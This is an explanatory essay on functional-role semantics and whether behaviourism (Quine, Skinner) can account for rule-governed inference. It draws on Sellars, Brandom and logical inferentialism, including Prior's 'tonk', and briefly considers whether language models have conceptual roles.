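# Functional-role semantics and whether behaviourism can explain rule-governed language, in speakers and in neural networks

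## What the dispute is about

Functional-role semantics is a theory of what gives words and thoughts their content, meaning what they say or are about. According to the theory, an expression gets its content from its role, which consists of what prompts people to use it, what they may infer from it and what they go on to do. Behaviourists, who explain or define mind and language by observable behaviour, have tried to account for the same connections by stimuli, responses and habits. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how much of language such an account can cover, and the argument now extends to neural networks that learn language through training.

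One explanation of why the word "red" means what it does appeals to how people learn it. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a simplified case in which "Red" is a complete remark. Society rewards a learner for saying it while looking at something red and penalises the learner for saying it while looking at anything else. Eventually the learner says "red" near red things. Another explanation appeals to the word's place in a system. Someone who calls a ball red is allowed to call it coloured, but not to call the same surface green. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* defends this second explanation by comparing people to thermostats, which also respond reliably to their surroundings but which nobody credits with understanding. A person who grasps the concept red also knows that red things are coloured and are not blue.

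A behaviourist can reply that trainers can reward the step from "red" to "coloured" just as they reward saying "red" in front of a tomato. Quine held that all connections among sentences ultimately come from conditioning of this sort. Both sides can therefore agree that the connections matter, but they disagree about what a connection is, and in particular about whether a description of the speaker's habits leaves out the fact that the step is permitted.

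### The basic terms

An inference is a step from one or more claims to another claim that they are supposed to support, as when someone hears that Tom is Ann's brother and concludes that Tom has parents. Functional-role theorists give inference a special place because "use", taken broadly, includes the use of things that have no meaning, such as hammers and the sound "um", from which no claim follows.

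The functional role (or "conceptual role") of an expression is the whole pattern of causes, inferences and effects in which it takes part. Its inferential role is the part that consists of links to other expressions. Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher whose work influenced most later versions of the theory, included the steps from perception into language and from language into action, as well as the steps from one expression to another. Some theorists count only the links within language, and this choice greatly affects whether text alone could supply a role.

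A disposition is what a speaker or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Sugar in an unopened packet is soluble, although it has never touched water. Similarly, a speaker may be disposed to agree that a particular tomato is red even if no one ever asks.

A rule-governed connection is a link between expressions that a speaker can make correctly or incorrectly, not just often or seldom. Many English speakers think of "pepper" when they hear "salt", but it isn't a mistake to think of the sea instead. Someone who says that a ball is red but denies that it has any colour has made a mistake, even if they have never heard a rule about red and coloured. Philosophers disagree about whether there has to be a rule at all, stated or unstated.

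### Three behaviourisms

The word "behaviourism" covers several claims, and an objection to one of them often leaves the others standing.

Psychological behaviourism is a claim about the causes of behaviour. John Watson and B. F. Skinner, its best-known American proponents, looked for them in the environment and the learner's history, without final appeal to inner mental events. The standard illustration, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, is a hungry rat in a chamber. If food follows when the rat presses a lever while a light is on, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on. The light is the stimulus, the press is the response and the food is the reinforcement. Skinner extended this treatment to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). His kind of behaviourism also assumes that learners have no innate principles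 and that a single general-purpose process does all the learning (Gallistel 1998, *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*). Such a theory could correctly explain how someone came to utter a word without explaining what the word means.

Logical behaviourism concerns the meaning of mental words. Carl Hempel held that every meaningful psychological statement translates into a statement about physical behaviour, and Gilbert Ryle's work is the usual example of a less formal version. On this view, "Mira understands the word 'red'" describes what Mira would do: hand over the red ball on request, call a tomato red, object if someone calls grass red. One objection is that the translations rely on other mental words. Believing that one has a dental appointment at two is supposed to be a tendency to turn up at two, but only a person who also wants to keep the appointment has that tendency, and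 "wants" is itself a mental word. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, raises another objection. People explain Brad's jealous behaviour by his jealousy, but if his jealousy just is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the pattern, since nothing causes itself. A psychologist who explains speech by reinforcement, without trying to translate mental words, can consistently accept both objections.

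Quine's view, which may be called semantic behaviourism, is about the meaning of expressions in general. Learners of a language have only publicly observable cues to go on, so Quine saw no justification for comparing meanings except through speakers' dispositions to respond openly to observable stimulation. He made this idea exact by defining the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence S. A stimulation is a repeatable pattern of light at the eyes, or of input to the other senses, over a short time. An investigator gives the speaker a stimulation σ′ and asks S, then gives σ and asks S again. The stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of S if there is some σ′ for which the speaker would dissent the first time and assent the second. Exchanging assent and dissent gives the *negative stimulus meaning*, and the stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of the two. It holds for one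 speaker at one date, and for stimulations up to a chosen maximum length.

In Quine's example, a linguist in the jungle hears the unknown sentence "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and compares its stimulus meaning with that of "Rabbit". The two never match perfectly. Suppose a certain fly lives around rabbits there. A local who gets a poor glimpse of an animal but sees the fly nearby will assent to "Gavagai", while the linguist, who doesn't know about the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit" on the same evidence. Quine conceded that stimulus meaning falls short of what people intuitively expect from "meaning". But he replied that no experiment separates what a speaker knows about the word from what the speaker knows about rabbits, so the linguist has no purer meaning to find. Stimulus meaning is least informative for sentences such as "Copper oxide is green", which a chemist accepts whatever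 is in view. A functional-role theorist would look at how such sentences are linked to other sentences. Quine, who described a theory as a fabric of sentences, also took those links seriously.

People confuse these claims partly because Skinner held more than one of them. He explained behaviour by its history and also tried to give mental terms a behavioural interpretation. Decock (2010) argues in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* that the linguist Leonard Bloomfield and his followers influenced Quine more directly than Skinner did. Sellars also noted a looser sense of "behaviourist" that covers anyone who insists on testing hypotheses about psychological events against behaviour. Almost everyone in this dispute would accept that label, and accepting it does not commit them to the view that meaning consists of behaviour.

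### Two senses of "network"

When philosophers describe a language as a network, the items are expressions. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, Noam Chomsky used the word "network" for Quine's picture of language, in which sentences are associated with one another and some are also associated with stimulus conditions. For a functional-role theorist of Sellars's kind, the links are permitted steps. "Red" is linked to "coloured" because a speaker may move from the first to the second, and "red" and "green" exclude each other. Such a network is an abstract description of a practice, not of the brain's physical structure.

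An artificial neural network is a computation made up of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. A unit need not correspond to any word. Connections between units differ in strength, but they are not inferences and cannot be valid or invalid.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece. After "The colour of blood is", a well-trained model assigns "red" a high probability. A *weight* is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one value in the network affects another. Training changes the weights by small amounts, over an enormous quantity of text, to raise the probability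 of the piece that actually came next. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. The weights correspond roughly to a speaker's standing dispositions, and the activations to what happens in the speaker on a particular occasion.

The two senses of "network" are easy to confuse because both kinds of network have links formed by learning, and because they share some ancestry. Connectionism, the neural-network modelling that psychologists developed in the 1980s, has roots in associationism, the old doctrine that the mind learns by pairing one thing with another. Behaviourism grew from the same doctrine. These similarities do not show that a trained neural network contains a network of permitted steps. Someone would have to show that its activations relate to each other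 as "red" relates to "coloured" and to "green", and then that those relations count as inference.

### Two questions about correct links

"Can behaviourism explain language?" combines two questions that call for different evidence. The first is how speakers come to make the correct links. This is a question about causes, so facts about children, teaching and practice bear on it. Chomsky read Quine's picture of sentences joined by conditioning as a factual claim about the knowledge a speaker acquires, and if it is one, it could turn out to be false.

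The other question is what makes the links correct. Suppose a family rewards a child every time the child goes from "it is a whale" to "it is a fish". The training fully explains why the child now takes that step, but the step is still wrong. A behaviourist may try to explain correctness through other behaviour, such as the corrections a wider community would make. Whether or not this succeeds, it addresses a different question from why the child takes the step.

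How people acquire linguistic habits and what makes those habits correct are separate questions. A philosopher can therefore consistently accept that conditioning produces the habits but deny that their correctness reduces to facts about conditioning. Sellars held a view of this kind.

### From Wittgenstein to Brandom

The modern theory begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Wittgenstein did not give a systematic account of which uses count. Sellars came much closer, beginning with papers such as *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), and he was arguably the first to put inference explicitly at the centre of the theory of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he treated a statement of meaning as a way of classifying words by function. On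 this view, to say that the German word "rot" means red is to say that "rot" does the relevant job in German that "red" does in English. Part of that job is the step from "this is red" to "this is coloured", which is good because of what the words mean, not because of the grammatical form of the sentences. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions in his account are. The objection is central to the dispute because a behaviourist and an opponent of behaviourism can both use the word "move" and mean very different things by it.

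Gilbert Harman and Ned Block extended the idea from public speech to the mind. Harman, as excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, includes in a concept's functional role its part in perception and in the practical reasoning that leads to action, and its relations to things in the world. He thought that a purely internal role was not a coherent alternative. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds a symbol's role inside a brain or a computer to the social use of words, and he counts the effects a thought would have in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. Adding this internal role allows the theory to apply to a machine's internal states. It also distinguishes the theory from behaviourism, which excludes inner causes of this kind from its account of meaning.

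Harman and Block belong to the naturalist side of the main division among functional-role theorists. Naturalists describe the role without words such as "ought" or "correct". Regularists identify it with the transitions a person generally makes, and dispositionalists with those the person would make in various circumstances, actual or not. Normativists hold that the role consists of the transitions a speaker ought to make or may make, and that these norms constitute the meaning rather than merely follow from it. For a simple regularist, the child's habit of passing from "whale" to "fish" is part of what the child means by "whale", and the theory needs something more before it can call the habit a mistake. A normativist can call it a mistake at once, but then has to explain where the standard comes from.

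Robert Brandom, the most prominent normativist, places the standard in a social practice. On his account, to assert something is to take on a commitment. Other speakers keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim, and they may ask for reasons. So norms can depend on what people do without being summaries of what people usually do.

The same division shapes what philosophers say about language models. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) take a broadly naturalist line. They argue that conceptual role depends on how internal states relate to one another, so finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining those states, and knowing its architecture, training data or training objective is not enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether conceptual-role theory applies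 to these models, because the patterns in them do not resemble the processing the theory describes. That disagreement is at least partly about what happens inside the models, and experiments can bear on it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from Brandom and raises a different obstacle, which is that a language model produces candidate moves while human beings settle whether those moves count as justified. If that is right, even a complete map of the model's activations would leave out something that meaning requires and that lies in the practice around the model.

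## How a functional role fixes the content of an expression

Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game such as chess. A piece of wood is a bishop because of how players may move it, and a bottle top can replace it if the players agree to treat it as a bishop. *Some Reflections on Language Games* treats sentences as positions in such a game. Speakers enter a position, move from one to another, and sometimes leave the game by acting.

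### Positions and transitions

Suppose a speaker is looking at an orange pencil on a desk. In the lines below, quotation marks enclose positions in the language, and each arrow stands for a learned step.

- an orange pencil in view → "This is orange"
- "This is orange" → "This is coloured"
- "I will now pick up the pencil" → picking up the pencil

A speaker who responds to the pencil with "This is orange" makes a language-entry transition. The transition begins with a situation, not a sentence, so the speaker infers nothing in making it. The step from "This is orange" to "This is coloured" is a move, because both are sentences in the language. Picking up the pencil after saying "I will now pick up the pencil" is a language-exit transition, which ends in an action.

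Sellars (1974) returned to these steps in *Meaning as Functional Classification* and counted responses to some of the speaker's own states as entries too, which would cover "I have a headache". He also described moves partly by what speakers avoid. Their sentences tend to occur in patterns of valid inference and tend not to occur in combinations that violate logic, and he thought the avoidance was by far the more important. Tom might utter the sounds "It is not raining" but also be disposed, even when the weather matters to him, to think out loud "It is raining and it is not raining". Sellars thought it would then be absurd to report that Tom had said that it was not raining. Tom doesn't avoid contradictions when he uses "not", so his word doesn't have the function of the English one.

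Making a move also differs from thinking about one. In another of Sellars's examples, Jones says "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that anyone entitled to the first sentence is entitled to the second, notes that he is entitled to the first, states it, and then states the second. Both men produce the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones infers the second from the first, while Smith works out what he is allowed to say and then says it. The example partly answers Gauker's complaint that Sellars never makes clear what a move is, because it rules out one candidate. It does not show whether Jones does more than produce the sentences in a habitual order, and a behaviourist could say that he does not.

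Only a whole sentence can be a position, since a speaker who utters only the word "vixen" has usually claimed nothing. A word's role is therefore its regular contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified role for "vixen": a speaker may go from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen", and from there to "x is a mammal". Different kinds of step matter most for different words. "Orange" depends heavily on entries, the steps from perception to a sentence, while "and" has hardly any entries of its own. The "will" in "I will now raise my hand" would serve no purpose if no action ever followed.

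### Formal and material moves

The move from "This is orange" to "This is coloured" is a material move. It is good because of what "orange" and "coloured" mean, and it stops being good if someone replaces "coloured" with "wooden". A formal move survives any such replacement, provided that the speaker makes it consistently. For example:

- "Everything orange is coloured" and "This is orange" → "This is coloured"
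- "Everything orange is wooden" and "This is orange" → "This is wooden"

Both of these are valid, although one of them has a false premise.

A speaker may assert "Everything orange is coloured" at any point in the game, without first seeing anything or saying anything else. Sellars called such sentences *auxiliary positions*. "Every pencil on this desk is orange" is not one of them, because a speaker has to look at the desk first.

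An auxiliary position and a formal move can together replace a material move. Conversely, a community that allows the material move from "This is orange" to "This is coloured" does not need the general sentence as an auxiliary position. A language could therefore have no auxiliary positions, as long as its speakers had material moves.

A language could not do without moves, however. Lewis Carroll showed why in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose the tortoise accepts "Everything orange is coloured" and "This is orange", but refuses to conclude "This is coloured" until the principle behind the step is added as a premise. Achilles adds "If everything orange is coloured and this is orange, then this is coloured". The tortoise accepts that too, then asks for the principle that leads from all three premises to the conclusion. Each added premise gives the tortoise another position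 to occupy but does not take it to the conclusion. To get there, a speaker must at some point go from one sentence to another without first adding the principle behind that step as a premise.

Many philosophers would say that material moves are only formal moves with a premise left out. On their view, someone who says "Lightning, so shortly thunder" relies on an unspoken generalisation about lightning. Sellars disagreed in *Inference and Meaning* (1953), partly because he took counterfactuals such as "If there had been lightning, there would have been thunder" to express material rules of inference. If he was right, the material moves come first and the generalisation puts them into words.

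A child who has seen lightning but never connected it with thunder seems to understand the word "lightning" quite well, so the step from "lightning" to "thunder" may belong to what people know about storms rather than to what the word means. The step from "orange" to "coloured" seems more clearly part of the word's meaning, but functional-role theorists have no agreed test for separating the two kinds of step. Some of them, including Sellars, let laws of nature contribute to meaning, so they have to explain how people with different beliefs about nature can mean the same thing.

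### Statements of meaning

The grammar of "'rot' means red" suggests a relation between the German word and something else, the colour red or perhaps the concept of it. This seems to conflict with the claim that the sentence classifies the word by its job. Sellars replied that "means" is a special form of "is" and does not stand for a relation.

His main example is "'Und' (in German) means and". The last word does not join two sentences here, as "and" normally does, so it must have some other use. One might put it in quotation marks and write "'Und' means 'and'", but that sentence says only that two words share a meaning, and someone who knew neither word could learn it without finding out what either one means. The original gives the meaning to anyone who speaks English. To show how it does so, Sellars introduced a new kind of quotation mark, the dot quote. The expression •and• is a general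 noun, like "bishop". It applies to any item, in any language, that functions in that language as "and" functions in English. His analyses of the two statements are:

- "und"s (in German) are •and•s
- "rot"s (in German) are •red•s

The plurals are deliberate because "the German word 'und'" refers to the many utterances and inscriptions of it, just as "The lion is tawny" is about lions and not about an abstract Lion. Sellars compared "The pub is the poor man's club", which classifies pubs rather than identifying one object with another. He treated abstract nouns in the same way. On his reading, "'Dreieckig' stands for triangularity" means only that "dreieckig"s are •triangular•s, although it seems to connect a German word with an eternal object.

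Classifying by function depends on the purpose at hand. Sellars imagined that Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both", while English speakers used "or" only for "one or the other but not both". A translator could still count "oder"s as •or•s for some purposes, because the two uses have so much in common, but would say only that the words are similar for others. People easily make such comparisons about games, where they find the bowler in cricket like the pitcher in baseball, and a bishop more like a castle than like a knight. Sameness of meaning is then one end of a scale of similarity, which is unsatisfying for a theory that needs a yes-or-no answer to whether two speakers mean the same thing.

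Sellars accepted that red things cause people to say "rot". These entry transitions from red things to the word are part of the role by which he classified it, but he denied that the verb "means" names the connection. The sentence "'Rot' means red" identifies the German word's role for an English speaker but does not describe it. Sellars held that one could in principle describe a language completely by listing its rules, without using any statement of meaning, but that people rely on translation because they would find many of the rules difficult or impossible to write down. His account of "means" therefore needs at least some examples in which someone writes the rules down.

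### "And", "tonk" and what rules can do

Logic supplies the clearest examples. According to logical inferentialism, the rules of inference for a logical word determine what it means. Hjortland and Standefer, in *Inferentialism, Structure, and Conservativeness*, begin with "and", which has an introduction rule and an elimination rule:

- Introduction: from A together with B, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A; from "A and B", infer B.

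The introduction rule states when a speaker is entitled to assert "A and B", and the elimination rule states what the speaker is committed to by asserting it. Neither rule refers to truth or to an object called conjunction. Two words governed by these rules are also interchangeable in inference. Suppose a language contains both "and" and "&", with the same rules for each. From "A and B" a speaker may infer A and B separately, and from these the introduction rule for "&" yields "A & B". The same steps lead from "A & B" back to "A and B". Any difference between the two words, perhaps in tone, doesn't affect which inferences are valid.

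The logician Arthur Prior tried to reduce this idea to absurdity in 1960. If rules were enough to give a word its meaning, he suggested, anyone could create a meaningful word by writing down rules. He gave the word "tonk" an introduction rule like one of the rules for "or" and an elimination rule like one of the rules for "and":

- Introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B".
- Elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B.

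In a language with "tonk", a speaker who accepts "Snow is white" may infer "Snow is white tonk the moon is hollow", and from that "The moon is hollow". Any sentence follows from any other in the same way. Since the language allows every inference, we cannot use its inferences to tell one word from another.

One reply, given in *Tonk, Syntax, Semantics, Pragmatics* (2024), is that "tonk" fails because it has no truth table. Suppose A is true and B is false. "A tonk B" must then be true, because the introduction rule lets us infer it from A, but it must also be false, because the elimination rule lets us infer B from it. However, this reply uses truth to decide which rules are acceptable, so anyone who wants to explain meaning by inference alone needs a different diagnosis.

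Nuel Belnap, another logician, proposed in 1962 that the rules for a new word must not make valid any inference that contains only old words and was not valid before. Logicians call an addition that meets this condition a *conservative extension*. "Tonk" fails the condition because its rules let a speaker infer "The moon is hollow" from "Snow is white", an inference that does not contain "tonk" and was not valid before. "And" meets the condition because a speaker must already have both A and B to infer "A and B" by the introduction rule, so the elimination rule returns only what the speaker had before.

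Brandom has a further reason for accepting the condition. He thinks that material inferences give ordinary words their content and that logical words make those inferences explicit. A speaker who says "If it is orange, it is coloured" puts into words an inference that speakers were already permitted to make. Hjortland and Standefer report that he concludes that logical words must not create new inferences among existing sentences, because that would change the contents they are supposed to make explicit.

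Belnap's condition works well for "and" and "tonk", but whether a word passes can depend on which other words the language already contains. Logicians have therefore looked for a test, usually called *harmony*, that applies to the rules for one word at a time. Under this test, the elimination rule should take out only what the introduction rule put in. One way to make this exact is to require that any proof that introduces a word and immediately eliminates it can be rewritten without those two steps.

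Hjortland and Standefer describe a sentence, written •, that meets this requirement but still lets a speaker prove a contradiction. (This dot has nothing to do with Sellars's quotation marks.) Its introduction rule lets a speaker assert • after deriving a contradiction from the assumption that •. Its elimination rule lets a speaker infer a contradiction from •. A speaker who assumes • can therefore derive a contradiction by elimination. By introduction, the speaker may then assert • without assuming anything, and a second use of elimination yields a contradiction that rests on no assumptions. Each detour can be rewritten, but the rewriting never ends.

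The word "not" raises a more serious problem. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a speaker may infer A from "not not A". The formula ((A ⊃ B) ⊃ A) ⊃ A, where ⊃ means "if … then", contains no negation, but it cannot be proved from the usual introduction and elimination rules for "if" alone. Adding the classical rules for "not" makes it provable, so classical "not" fails Belnap's test. Michael Dummett and others concluded that the classical rules do not give "not" a coherent meaning and that people should use a weaker logic.

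That conclusion can be avoided because, as Hjortland and Standefer point out, classical "not" passes the test in a system whose arguments may have several conclusions at once. Greg Restall interpreted such arguments in terms of what people do: nobody can coherently assert all the premises while denying all the conclusions. The rule for "not" then implies that someone who cannot coherently assert A cannot coherently deny "not A". In this system, the troublesome formula can be proved from the rules for "if" without using those for "not". The verdict on "not" therefore depends on whether the theory describes a practice of asserting only, or one of asserting and denying.

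Other general features of a practice matter in the same way. The argument from "Snow is white" to "The moon is hollow" chains two inferences, so it fails if the practice does not always allow chaining. *The Meaning of Tonk* examines a system, due to the logician David Ripley, that gives up unrestricted chaining and can include "tonk" conservatively. Hjortland and Standefer also imagine a community in which a good argument must use all its premises, and they mention early twentieth-century geometers who counted how often a proof used an assumption. Prior's example refutes the claim that any list of rules gives a word a meaning, but not the claim that rules give "and" its meaning, which they do only as part of a whole way of arguing.

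### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

Unlike logical words, most words have no short list of rules. Brandom describes their roles in terms of the commitments and entitlements that speakers keep track of. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Some inferences transfer commitment. For example, anyone committed to "This is orange" is also committed to "This is coloured". Other inferences transfer only entitlement. A speaker entitled to "This match is dry" has some entitlement to claim that it will light, but can accept the first claim without accepting the second. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

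Incompatibility can separate words that inference does not. Consider a language with four sentences about a single tile.

| Sentence | What else the speaker may infer | What the speaker may not also claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It is red" | "It is coloured" | "It is green" |
| "It is vivid" | "It is coloured" | nothing |
| "It is green" | "It is coloured" | "It is red" |
| "It is coloured" | nothing | nothing |

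"Red" and "vivid" have the same consequences, and no other sentence implies either of them. A theory based only on inferences would give them the same role. They differ because a speaker who has called the tile green may then call it vivid but not red.

Brandom also uses incompatibility to define a kind of entailment. One claim entails another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. The four sentences in the table are too few for this definition to work. None of them is incompatible with "It is vivid", so they would all entail it, including "It is red". Adding "It is pale" and "It is colourless" fixes this. "Vivid" is now incompatible with "pale" and "colourless", "red" with "green" and "colourless", and "coloured" only with "colourless". "Red" still entails "coloured", because "colourless" is incompatible with both. "Red" no longer entails "vivid",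 because a pale tile can be red but not vivid.

If someone exchanged "red" and "green" throughout the table, the pattern would stay the same, so you could not tell from the pattern which word is for the colour of tomatoes. Adding more sentences of this kind would not help. A theorist who includes entry transitions can say that speakers learn to use one word in front of tomatoes and the other in front of grass. One who counts only links inside the language needs another answer, perhaps that a complete vocabulary would not be so symmetrical.

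Critics also object that functional-role semantics is circular, because it explains meaning by inference, and inferences connect claims that already have meaning. Brandom instead describes what speakers ought to do (their commitments) and what they may do (their entitlements). This avoids the circle only if people can treat one another as committed or entitled without first knowing what their words mean. He thinks they can, because he traces these norms to how people respond to one another. A naturalist avoids the circle by describing causes instead of norms.

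Jason Stanley, a philosopher of language, made a more practical complaint in a 2006 blog post, calling work on conceptual role at best useless for understanding how language relates to the world. *Meaning and the World* (Simonelli 2022) describes the outlook behind this complaint, which is that nearly all specialists in the study of meaning start from reference and truth and make progress within a shared framework, while advocates of conceptual role have not agreed on one. One version of the approach Stanley preferred goes back to Donald Davidson. Gauker explains that Davidson gave the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true, and tried to derive those statements from a general theory of truth for the language.

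Simonelli argues that only a theory based on roles can explain how language relates to the world. He developed much of his positive theory with a research group on logic led by Brandom and Ulf Hlobil. His main example is a small language whose speakers can call things white, gray or black, compare them as lighter, darker or the same shade, and use "not", "and" and "or". They know that "a is gray" is incompatible with "a is white". A standard theory explains this knowledge by something outside language, for instance the fact that no possible world (a complete way that things might have been) contains an object that is both gray and white all over. Simonelli reverses the explanation. He assigns meanings to the sentences entirely through the rules for using them, and argues that what looks like knowledge about properties and possible worlds is really knowledge of those rules, expressed as if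 it were about the world. He later enlarges the language so that its speakers can say that, necessarily, anything black is darker than anything gray.

The proposal is attractive for colours, since nobody needs an experiment to learn that black things are darker than gray ones. It is harder to apply to "Water contains hydrogen", which many philosophers also regard as a necessary truth but which chemists had to discover. Simonelli leaves the application to natural languages for other work. His theory gives conceptual-role semantics a formal framework, but it does not yet cover as much as the theories Stanley was defending.

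### Arguments for the theory

The comparison with thermostats, which respond to heat but have no concept of it, is an argument against the rival theory that the content of a word or thought is whatever typically causes it. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed sophisticated versions of this theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from the comparison that responding reliably cannot be enough to grasp a concept, even if some concepts require it, and that one must also grasp inferential links.

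The negative half of this argument is convincing against the simplest causal theory. The positive half needs more support, because a thermostat lacks experiences, goals of its own and the ability to learn, as well as inferences. An engineer could add a circuit that shows "not cold" whenever the device registers heat, and another that blocks the display "freezing". These links would resemble inferences, but hardly anyone would credit the device with a concept. A naturalist could reply that it needs many more links, and a normativist that its links are only causes and that nobody holds the device to them. Both replies have some force, but they support different theories, so the example alone is not enough to choose between them.

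A different argument goes back to Gottlob Frege. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same substance, yet a person who learned one expression in the kitchen and the other from a chemistry book can rationally accept "Table salt dissolves" and doubt "Sodium chloride dissolves". If the expressions contributed only their reference, the two sentences would mean the same thing, and the person would be accepting and doubting it at once. Functional roles easily explain the difference. The person infers "This will season the soup" from "This is table salt", but infers nothing about soup from "This is sodium chloride".

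The example is good evidence that content includes more than reference, but reference may still be part of it. Frege himself kept reference and added a second component, which he called sense. Explaining content by inference also risks finding too many differences in meaning. Someone who has learned "sofa" in one house and "couch" in another might wonder whether every couch is a sofa. If any difference in what a person will infer is a difference in meaning, these words differ in meaning for that person, and perhaps no two words ever mean the same. The scale of similarity that Sellars described helps with this problem. For most purposes "sofa"s are •couch•es, and someone who needs to explain the person's puzzlement can use a finer classification.

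A more controversial argument starts from the idea that beliefs cause behaviour. If causes of behaviour have to be inside the person, then the content that explains the behaviour should depend only on what is inside. This supports only the narrower version of the theory, in which roles are made up of links among a person's internal states. Sellars's entry and exit transitions connect words with pencils and hands, so a theorist who accepts the argument has to drop them or describe them only as far as the nerves. The narrower version has trouble with thought experiments about people who are internally alike but live in different surroundings, because these people's words seem to refer to different things.

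The most general argument is that a word gets its meaning from its use rather than from something attached to it. By itself, a word is a noise or a mark that might have meant something else, or nothing. *An Inferentialist Approach to Semantics* (2008) considers the picture of a meaning as an item glued to a sound, as parents give a name to a baby. The picture suits names, but it already runs into trouble with common nouns, and the physical world does not contain enough suitable objects for all the other words. A mental image does not solve the problem, because an image of a red patch could stand for red, for squares or for paint samples, and whoever has the image still needs to know how to apply it. Wittgenstein commented that anything accompanying a sign "would for us just be another sign". A use does not need interpreting in this way, because it already includes how people apply the word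 from one occasion to the next.

Sellars argued that a person who says "2 + 2 = 4" differs from a parrot that utters it in how the person's utterances fit together and fit the situation. The person will also say that 4 − 2 = 2, and will not put out five plates for two couples. Sellars did not explain the difference by some separate, wordless knowledge of what the sounds mean.

This is a strong argument against explaining a word's meaning by something that accompanies it, such as an image. But causal theorists also accept that signs have no meaning in themselves, and they explain meaning by a relation between the sign and things in the world, not by an accompanying image. The argument gives no reason to prefer relations among signs to relations between signs and things. It is also unclear why linking a meaningless mark to other meaningless marks should produce meaning when linking it to an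 image did not. In chess, rules alone can make a piece of wood a bishop, but a bishop is not about anything, whereas "This is red" is about the thing in front of the speaker.

The way people ordinarily talk about meaning also counts in favour of functional-role semantics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people say that a foreign word means the same as an English one if it has the same role, and they are reluctant to say that a word has meaning if they can find no use for it. People also explain an unfamiliar word by offering a familiar one with a similar role, or by saying when to use it and what follows from it. A defender of truth conditions can accept these observations and treat role as evidence of meaning, as a fever is evidence of an infection. To reject that reply, a functional-role theorist has to show that once a word's role is known, nothing about its meaning remains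 to be explained.

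## How behaviourists explain the links between expressions

Functional-role theorists describe the steps that give a word its role, but this doesn't explain how speakers come to take them. Behaviourists say that speakers learn to go from things to words, and from one word to another, through the same general process by which a rat learns to press a lever.

### Operants and verbal classes

Skinner's basic unit is the *operant*, such as a rat's lever-pressing, which reinforcement makes more likely on similar occasions. Skinner (1969) stressed in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that an operant is a class of responses, not a single response. Rewarding someone for saying "hello" therefore strengthens both loud and quiet hellos.

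The stimulus has to be general too. Suppose a child says "red" in front of a tomato and wins praise. The child may be responding to the colour, the shape or the presence of food, and we cannot tell which from that one occasion. Skinner therefore looked at many occasions. If praise also follows "red" in front of fire engines, but not in front of green tomatoes, the praise depends on the colour. He called such dependencies among occasion, response and consequence *contingencies of reinforcement*.

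Skinner classified verbal responses by what controls them. A *mand*, such as "Water!", depends on what the speaker lacks or wants, and a listener reinforces it by supplying that thing. A *tact* depends on an object or event, as when a child sees a dog and says "dog". *Analyzing the Functional Interdependence of Verbal Behavior with Multiaxial Radar Charts* quotes Skinner's explanation that a mand lets the listener infer something about the speaker's condition, whatever the circumstances, while a tact lets the listener infer something about the circumstances, whatever the speaker's condition. The same word can be either. "Water" is a mand when a thirsty person says it and a tact when someone says it on noticing a leak.

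An *intraverbal*, Skinner's counterpart of an inference, is a verbal response to a verbal stimulus. His definition in *Verbal Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) excludes repeating a word and reading it aloud, because each part of the response then corresponds to a part of the stimulus. Examples of intraverbals are a child saying "go" after hearing "ready, steady" and an adult answering "four" to "two plus two".

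The tact corresponds roughly to Sellars's entry transition and the intraverbal to his move, but intraverbals include much more than inferences. *The influence of pure tacts and intraverbals* reports training children to answer "Milo" when they heard "blue" and "ten" when they heard "green". Those answers are intraverbals, although nobody could infer "Milo" from "blue".

A behaviourist who wants to distinguish the link between "red" and "coloured" from the link between "salt" and "pepper" must therefore look at how listeners respond when a speaker breaks each one. Listeners correct someone who calls a thing red but denies that it is coloured, but not someone who mentions salt without pepper. Such corrections could also explain why speakers avoid contradicting themselves, which Sellars considered the more important part of a word's function. This is a promising account of how the habits arise,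 but it leaves open whether a pattern of corrections is enough to make a step from one expression to another correct.

### What Skinner meant by a rule

In a 1966 paper, Skinner distinguished *contingency-shaped* from *rule-governed* behaviour. He compared a baseball player running to catch a ball with the commander of a ship trying to recover a falling satellite. Both try to be underneath the object when it lands. The results of earlier catches have shaped the player's running, while the commander, who has no such history, follows rules worked out from the available information.

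A "rule" in this sense is a verbal stimulus that at least partly describes contingencies. Proverbs, scientific laws and instructions are examples. Blacksmiths once taught apprentices to work the bellows with a verse about long strokes, quick on the way up and slow on the way down. An apprentice could pump correctly by reciting the verse, without looking at the fire.

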